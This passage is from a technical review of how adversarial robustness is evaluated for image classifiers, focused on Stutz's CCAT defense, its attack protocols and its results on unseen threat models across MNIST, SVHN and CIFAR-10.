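The 2021 results support the original protocol. The limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) is slightly larger than the 0.03 used in training, and when Stutz repeated the evaluation at 0.03, the automated search found fewer errors than his own attacks had. The 2022 result counts against the protocol, because an error of 92.5% leaves CCAT with very little robustness on CIFAR-10, even against the kind of alteration it was trained on. AT would probably have lost much less under the same evaluation. A single run of PGD-Conf against AT gives an error of 60.9%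 after 40 iterations and 60.8% after 2,000, and all 84 runs together give only 62.7%.

Stutz acknowledges that the 2022 result suggests very poor robustness, but he calls the protocol extreme and argues that the computation an effective attack requires may be protection enough in many applications. The new version of PGD-Conf took up to 2,077 minutes. If that covered the usual 1,000 test images, it comes to about two minutes per image, which might deter someone who needs to fool a model thousands of times an hour but would hardly stop someone who needs to fool it with a single image.

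A stronger attack that Chen and colleagues ran in 2023 supports the same conclusion. It went back to the approach of Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot and used about 30,000 iterations per image, compared with about 10,000 for the attack from the CCAT paper. It eliminated CCAT's lead on SVHN and raised the share of CIFAR-10 images on which CCAT failed from 56.3% to 72.3%. The new attack changed the targets, the step sizes and the total number of iterations together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them made the difference.

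Even this attack missed some adversarial examples. When Chen and colleagues added AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks not designed for models that reject inputs, the share of SVHN images that stayed safe at twice the training limit fell from 9.1% to 5.5%.

The later evidence therefore favors the second interpretation. Attacking CCAT takes a lot of computation, but its published errors of 39.1% and 68.4% are best treated as minimums.

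### Testing the attack instead of the defense

Adding more attacks can raise a lower bound, but it cannot show how much is still missing. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a direct check: run the attack on a model known to have adversarial examples and see whether it finds them. They build such a model separately for each test image:

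1. Sample many slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the allowed range and others exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly, and skip the image if it does not. Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, because the model gives it a different label from the original.
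4. Run the original attack on the new model and record whether it succeeds.
5. Try a similar number of random alterations to see how hard the task is.

An attack that often fails on these models is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but its failure does not prove that the defense is weak. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

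Defenses that reject inputs need two versions of the test. In the first, the copies at the limit must be accepted by the defense, so the attack has to find an accepted mistake. An attack that ignores rejection could still pass this version if the defense rarely rejects anything in the new task. The second version therefore requires the attack to find a mistake that the defense rejects. An attack that passes both versions must be taking rejection into account.

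This kind of test would suit CCAT, since the main doubt about its scores is whether the search for adversarial examples was strong enough. The test would need some adaptation because it replaces the output layer, which CCAT uses both to classify and to reject. Passing would still not be conclusive, because the planted adversarial examples may be easier to find than the real ones, especially in a model trained to have flat confidence over most of the allowed range.

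The quality of the code also matters. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) used the AttackBench benchmark to compare 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and the larger image collection ImageNet. Each attack had the same query budget and was scored on how close it came to the best result any attack achieved on each image. That best result corresponds to Stutz's per-example worst case.

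APGD, a well-known attack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one library's code and 26% with another's. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Readers can therefore learn little about an evaluation's strength from a list of attack names, and they can learn more from the public code for Stutz's attacks than from the count of 84 runs. But AttackBench has the same basic limit as his protocol, because it measures attacks only against the best result found so far.

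Even a model that survives every attack tried has no guarantee, so Stutz's thesis next covers conformal prediction, where a model outputs a set of classes that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses. That guarantee assumes that the images used for calibration come from the same source as those the method is later applied to, so it does not by itself cover images an attacker has altered.

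## Testing on threat models not used in training

The attacks described so far mostly use the threat model from AT and CCAT training, which for SVHN and CIFAR-10 allows L∞ alterations of at most 0.03. Stutz's protocol also attacks each model with alterations that were not used to train AT or CCAT.

### Overfitting to a threat model

On MNIST, AT trains with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and has a robust test error of 1.7% at that limit. At 0.4, its error rises to 100.0%, which testing only at 0.3 would not reveal.

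Stutz describes this as "overfitting" to the adversarial examples used in training. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training images and badly on new ones, and testers detect it by holding some images back. A model trained with AT can do well on new images and still fail against other threat models, because the adversarial examples it trained on all obey the same limit. AT trains the model to give the right answer only within ε of each training image, so adversarial examples often lie just beyond that distance. Testers need to hold back threat models as well as images, because held-back images can't reveal the problem if they are altered in the same way as the training images.

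This test matters more for CCAT than for most defenses, because its low confidence is supposed to carry over to alterations not used in training. On MNIST it largely does, with CCAT's error rising only from 7.4% at a limit of 0.3 to 11.9% at 0.4.

### The set-up

AT and CCAT both train on L∞ alterations only. The tests use these limits:

| Test | MNIST | SVHN and CIFAR-10 | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
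| L∞, seen in training | 0.3 | 0.03 | thresholded RErr |
| Larger L∞ | 0.4 | 0.06 | thresholded RErr |
| L2 | 3 | 2 | thresholded RErr |
| L1 | 18 | 24 | thresholded RErr |
| L0 | 15 | 10 | thresholded RErr |
| Adversarial frames | 2-pixel border | 3-pixel border | thresholded RErr |
| Distal examples | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.03 | FPR |
| Corrupted images | MNIST-C | CIFAR10-C (none for SVHN) | thresholded test error |

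For each norm, the protocol runs several attacks and keeps the worst result per image. PGD needs a different kind of step for each norm. Under L1, it moves only along the largest 1% of gradient values, and under L0, it keeps only the largest changes. Stutz found the step size harder to tune for these two norms, so PGD needed several restarts.

An adversarial frame changes only the border of an image, where the attacker can set the pixels to any value. A three-pixel border covers 348 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or about a third.

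Distal examples start from a random image instead of a photograph, and PGD then changes the image within the L∞ limit to raise the model's confidence. These images have no correct label, so any prediction the model accepts is a mistake, and the FPR is the share of them it accepts.

The corrupted images contain blur, noise, compression and similar damage, none of it optimized to fool a model. The score is the average error over all the corruption types. It counts only the images the model accepts and doesn't show how many the model rejects.

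### Results for each threat model

The table gives percentages, and lower is better throughout. AT here is the version that attacks half of each training batch.

| Dataset | Model | L∞ seen | L∞ larger | L0 | L1 | L2 | Frames | Distal | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | AT | 56.0 | 88.4 | 73.6 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 33.6 | 86.3 | – |
| SVHN | CCAT | 39.1 | 53.1 | 3.5 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | – |
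| SVHN | LID | 91.0 | 93.1 | 41.6 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 8.6 | – |
| SVHN | MAHA | 73.0 | 79.5 | 41.5 | 67.5 | 78.1 | 9.9 | 0.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 62.7 | 93.7 | 74.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 68.4 | 92.4 | 23.0 | 58.8 | 52.2 | 66.1 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 53.2 | 89.4 | 39.2 | 68.6 | 88.5 | 82.6 | 76.7 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 43.5 | 81.0 | 36.9 | 96.9 | 70.9 | 72.1 | 76.2 | 15.0 |
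| CIFAR-10 | LID | 99.0 | 99.2 | 47.0 | 89.4 | 70.6 | 66.1 | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAHA | 94.1 | 95.3 | 49.8 | 97.6 | 90.6 | 70.0 | 2.4 | 12.4 |

On SVHN, AT loses nearly all its robustness under L2 and L1. Attacking every training image instead of half doesn't help, since that version of AT has errors of 99.5% and 99.8%. CCAT has much lower errors than AT in every SVHN column.

The CIFAR-10 results are mixed. CCAT has the lowest measured error under L2, L1 and L0, and it ties with LID on frames. TRADES, the variant of AT mentioned earlier, does much better than CCAT on the L∞ attacks seen in training and on larger ones. The larger L∞ attacks are the unseen attacks closest to what CCAT trained on, so we would most expect its low confidence to extrapolate to them. CCAT's error on them is 92.4%, which means this extrapolation failed on CIFAR-10.

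CCAT accepts no distal examples, while AT accepts most of them. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, CCAT's error is 8.5%, lower than even an ordinary network's 12.3%.

### How fair the comparisons are

Multi-steepest descent (MSD) is adversarial training on L∞, L2 and L1 together. At each step of the attack, it tries a step under every norm and keeps the most damaging one. Unlike CCAT, MSD trains on L2 and L1 attacks, but at lower limits than the test uses. On CIFAR-10, the L2 limit is 0.5 in training and 2 in the test, and the L1 limit is 12 in training and 24 in the test. Stutz calls it surprising that CCAT still does better under both norms.

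The networks also differ in size. Stutz trained AT and CCAT on a network with 4.3 million weights but used published models for MSD (11.1 million) and TRADES (about 46.1 million). Size probably explains part of TRADES's lead on L∞. CCAT's error under Adaptive AutoAttack fell from 65.6% to 54.5% when Stutz retrained it on a much larger network. TRADES also attacks every training image, which tends to improve robustness.

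LID and MAHA are detectors added to an ordinary network. MAHA measures how far an input's internal features lie from those typical of each class, and LID estimates how the features of nearby inputs are spread around it. Both then use a small classifier to decide whether to reject the input. Stutz trained that classifier separately for each threat model, so the threat models were hardly "unseen" for these two detectors. He also attacked them less, with only the two versions of PGD, at most 25 restarts and no black-box attacks. Both differences favor the detectors, but they still do worse than CCAT in nearly every column. This makes CCAT's lead over them more convincing than its lead over TRADES or MSD.

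### Why CCAT's L2 errors are too low

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the L2 limit of 2 includes every alteration allowed in the seen L∞ test, because the largest of these has an L2 size of 1.66. An L2 attacker could therefore reuse every adversarial example that the L∞ attacks found. CCAT's measured errors are nevertheless lower under L2 than under L∞: 29.0% compared with 39.1% on SVHN, and 52.2% compared with 68.4% on CIFAR-10.

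A wider threat model can lower the error slightly, because it can also increase the number of images that pass the confidence threshold, which is the denominator of the error. But CCAT already accepts about 98% of unaltered SVHN images and 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so this number can barely grow. The L∞ adversarial examples alone imply L2 errors of at least about 38% on SVHN and 65% on CIFAR-10. The L2 attacks must have missed many adversarial examples that Stutz already had, and adding these to the L2 pool would have taken almost no extra work.

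CCAT still has a much lower error than AT after this correction, but on CIFAR-10 its lead over TRADES under L2 shrinks from about 19 points to about 6. The L∞ error of 92.5% from the 2022 evaluation weakens CCAT's results more, since by the same reasoning it implies an L2 error of at least about 88%. That is close to MSD's measured 88.5% and well above TRADES's 70.9%, although MSD and TRADES might also do worse under an equally long search.

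LID has the same inconsistency on CIFAR-10, where its error falls from 99.0% under L∞ to 70.6% under L2. The measured errors of AT, MSD and TRADES all rise, as they should. The L2 results seem to understate the error of models that are hard to attack, as single attack runs did on SVHN.

### Counting all unseen threat models together

In his thesis, Stutz added a stricter measure that counts an image as an error if any attack from any unseen threat model succeeds on it. The table gives thresholded RErr.

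| Model | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 without larger L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| CCAT | 23.9% | 61.1% | 94.8% | 77.6% |
| MSD | 99.2% | – | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| TRADES | 99.9% | – | 97.4% | 97.3% |

On every dataset, CCAT's combined error is higher than its error under any single threat model. On MNIST, the highest single error is 14.8%, under L0, and the combined error is 23.9%, so other threat models break many images that survive L0 attacks. On SVHN, the error rises from 53.1% under larger L∞ to 61.1% combined. On CIFAR-10, it rises only from 92.4% to 94.8%, since few images were left to break.

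CCAT has a large lead on MNIST and SVHN, but MSD does slightly better on CIFAR-10. CCAT is further behind there on FPR, which leaves out mistakes on unaltered images. Its FPR is 86.3%, compared with 84.1% for AT, 82.8% for TRADES and 76.2% for MSD.

The last column leaves out the larger L∞ attacks. Without them, CCAT's error drops by 17 points, while the other models' errors hardly change because L2 and L1 attacks already break them on most images. The column is useful for diagnosis because it traces CCAT's failure on CIFAR-10 to one threat model. Stutz prints the full result next to it.

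The 77.6% figure is much weaker evidence that CCAT is more robust. The omitted threat model is the one on which CCAT did worst, and that poor result is the reason given for omitting it. Omitting L1 instead would favor TRADES, whose worst result would be 81.0% rather than 96.9%, while CCAT's would still be 92.4%. A tester could defend omitting alterations of 0.06 by arguing beforehand that they are too visible to matter, but the protocol had already included them, and an attacker could still use them.

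The 77.6% figure is also too low for the reason given above. It still includes L2 attacks, so the 2022 result implies a combined error of at least about 88% even without the larger L∞ attacks. CCAT's lead over MSD's published 93.5% would then be at most about five points.

### What "unseen" means when the tester picks the list

Stutz calls a threat model unseen if training used no adversarial examples from it. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) use the stricter term "unforeseen" for an attack that the defense's designer does not know about and that leaves the correct label unchanged. L2, L1 and L0 attacks were well known when Stutz designed CCAT. A designer can keep such attacks out of training and still choose settings that happen to do well against them.

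Results on held-out threat models also predict less than results on held-out images. Test images come from the same source as the images a model will later be given, so the error on a sample estimates the error on the rest. Nobody can sample future attacks this way, so good results under L2, L1 and L0 are weak evidence of robustness to fog or to a sticker on a road sign.

Kang and colleagues tried to widen the list with six attacks on ImageNet models. One uses the L1 norm, and the others warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimizes each effect, for example by using PGD-style steps to adjust the intensity and direction of the snowflakes. Kang and colleagues advise against training on these six attacks, because the test would then no longer measure generalization. They say the list is not exhaustive.

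For each attack, they add up a model's accuracy at six sizes, divide by the best total that adversarial training against that same attack achieves, and multiply by 100. The final score is the average over the six attacks. In their experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, more L∞ training helped at first and then hurt:

| L∞ training limit (of 255 steps) | Score against L∞ | Average score against the six attacks |
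|---|---|---|
| none | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As the limit rises from 4 to 16, the model gains 17 points on the attack it trained on but loses about 5 on the others, so a tester using only L∞ would choose the model that is weaker against the others. Training on L2 instead gave a best average of 50.7. Kang, Sun and colleagues, in *Transfer of adversarial robustness between perturbation types*, likewise found that robustness to one kind of alteration sometimes reduces robustness to another.

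They use six sizes, while Stutz tests only one for each norm except L∞. One of their models, trained on L2, seemed to resist warping at small sizes but failed at larger ones. CCAT's results on CIFAR-10 could depend on size in the same way under L2 or L1, and testing a single size would not show it. However, Stutz's combined count is stricter in that it takes the worst case for each image instead of averaging over attacks.

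### Progress since the thesis

In his thesis, Stutz wrote that training for several threat models lowers robustness to each one, and that researchers usually study similar threat models together, such as L∞, L2 and L1. He wanted tests on a much wider range, including adversarial patches, geometric transformations and changes to an image's content.

Results from 2025 and 2026 show slow progress even on closely related threat models. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) presents a defense that sends each image to a suitable mix of expert networks. On CIFAR-100, 18.2% of images are still classified correctly under all three of L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, compared with 15.2% for MSD, the 2020 method in Stutz's comparison. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures are 39.7% and 35.8%. These scores were measured without rejection, so they are not comparable with CCAT's.

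Limits have also stayed moderate. *S2O* (2026) reports the best combined accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255 for L∞, 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Stutz's L2 limit is a third larger and his L1 limit is twice as large, which partly explains why so many models in his tests have errors near 100%.

Models trained for one norm still lose much of their robustness under others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for L∞ robustness. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under L∞, and L1 attacks lowered accuracy the most. The test used only two L2 attacks and one L1 attack, so the gap is a rough estimate, and stronger attacks could widen it.

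Larger alterations under the same norm also remain difficult. According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), new training objectives have brought only marginal gains over plain AT across different sizes, while larger models and ensembles help but require too much computation to be practical. CCAT, with its 92.4% on larger L∞ alterations, is therefore not the only defense that has yet to solve this problem.

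Adding more kinds of attack to training can reduce a model's overall robustness. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how training on one of 21 attacks affects robustness to others, starting from an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model. Training on Lp attacks helped against most "semantic" attacks, which imitate natural changes to an image, but training on most semantic attacks reduced Lp robustness. The losses outweighed the gains, so a defender can't expect to cover every attack by training on more of them.

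Defenders can also update a defense when a new attack appears. Stutz had suggested fine-tuning robust models as a reasonable first step, and *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to adapt a model to new threat models over time. Defenders who take this approach give up the claim that their defense withstands unforeseen attacks, and the model stays exposed until they notice the new attack and retrain.

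Stutz also wanted threat models closer to what attackers do. People who try to evade automatic content moderation on social media, for example, often succeed with simple filters, overlays and other ready-made edits. He considered standard benchmarks for such edits essential but much harder to build than Lp tests.

His last proposal was to rank threat models by the attacker's computing power as well as by the size of the alteration. The 2022 errors for CCAT on CIFAR-10, 59.9% after a short search and 92.5% after a long one, could then each count as a result for a different attacker, provided that no attack using less computing power does better.
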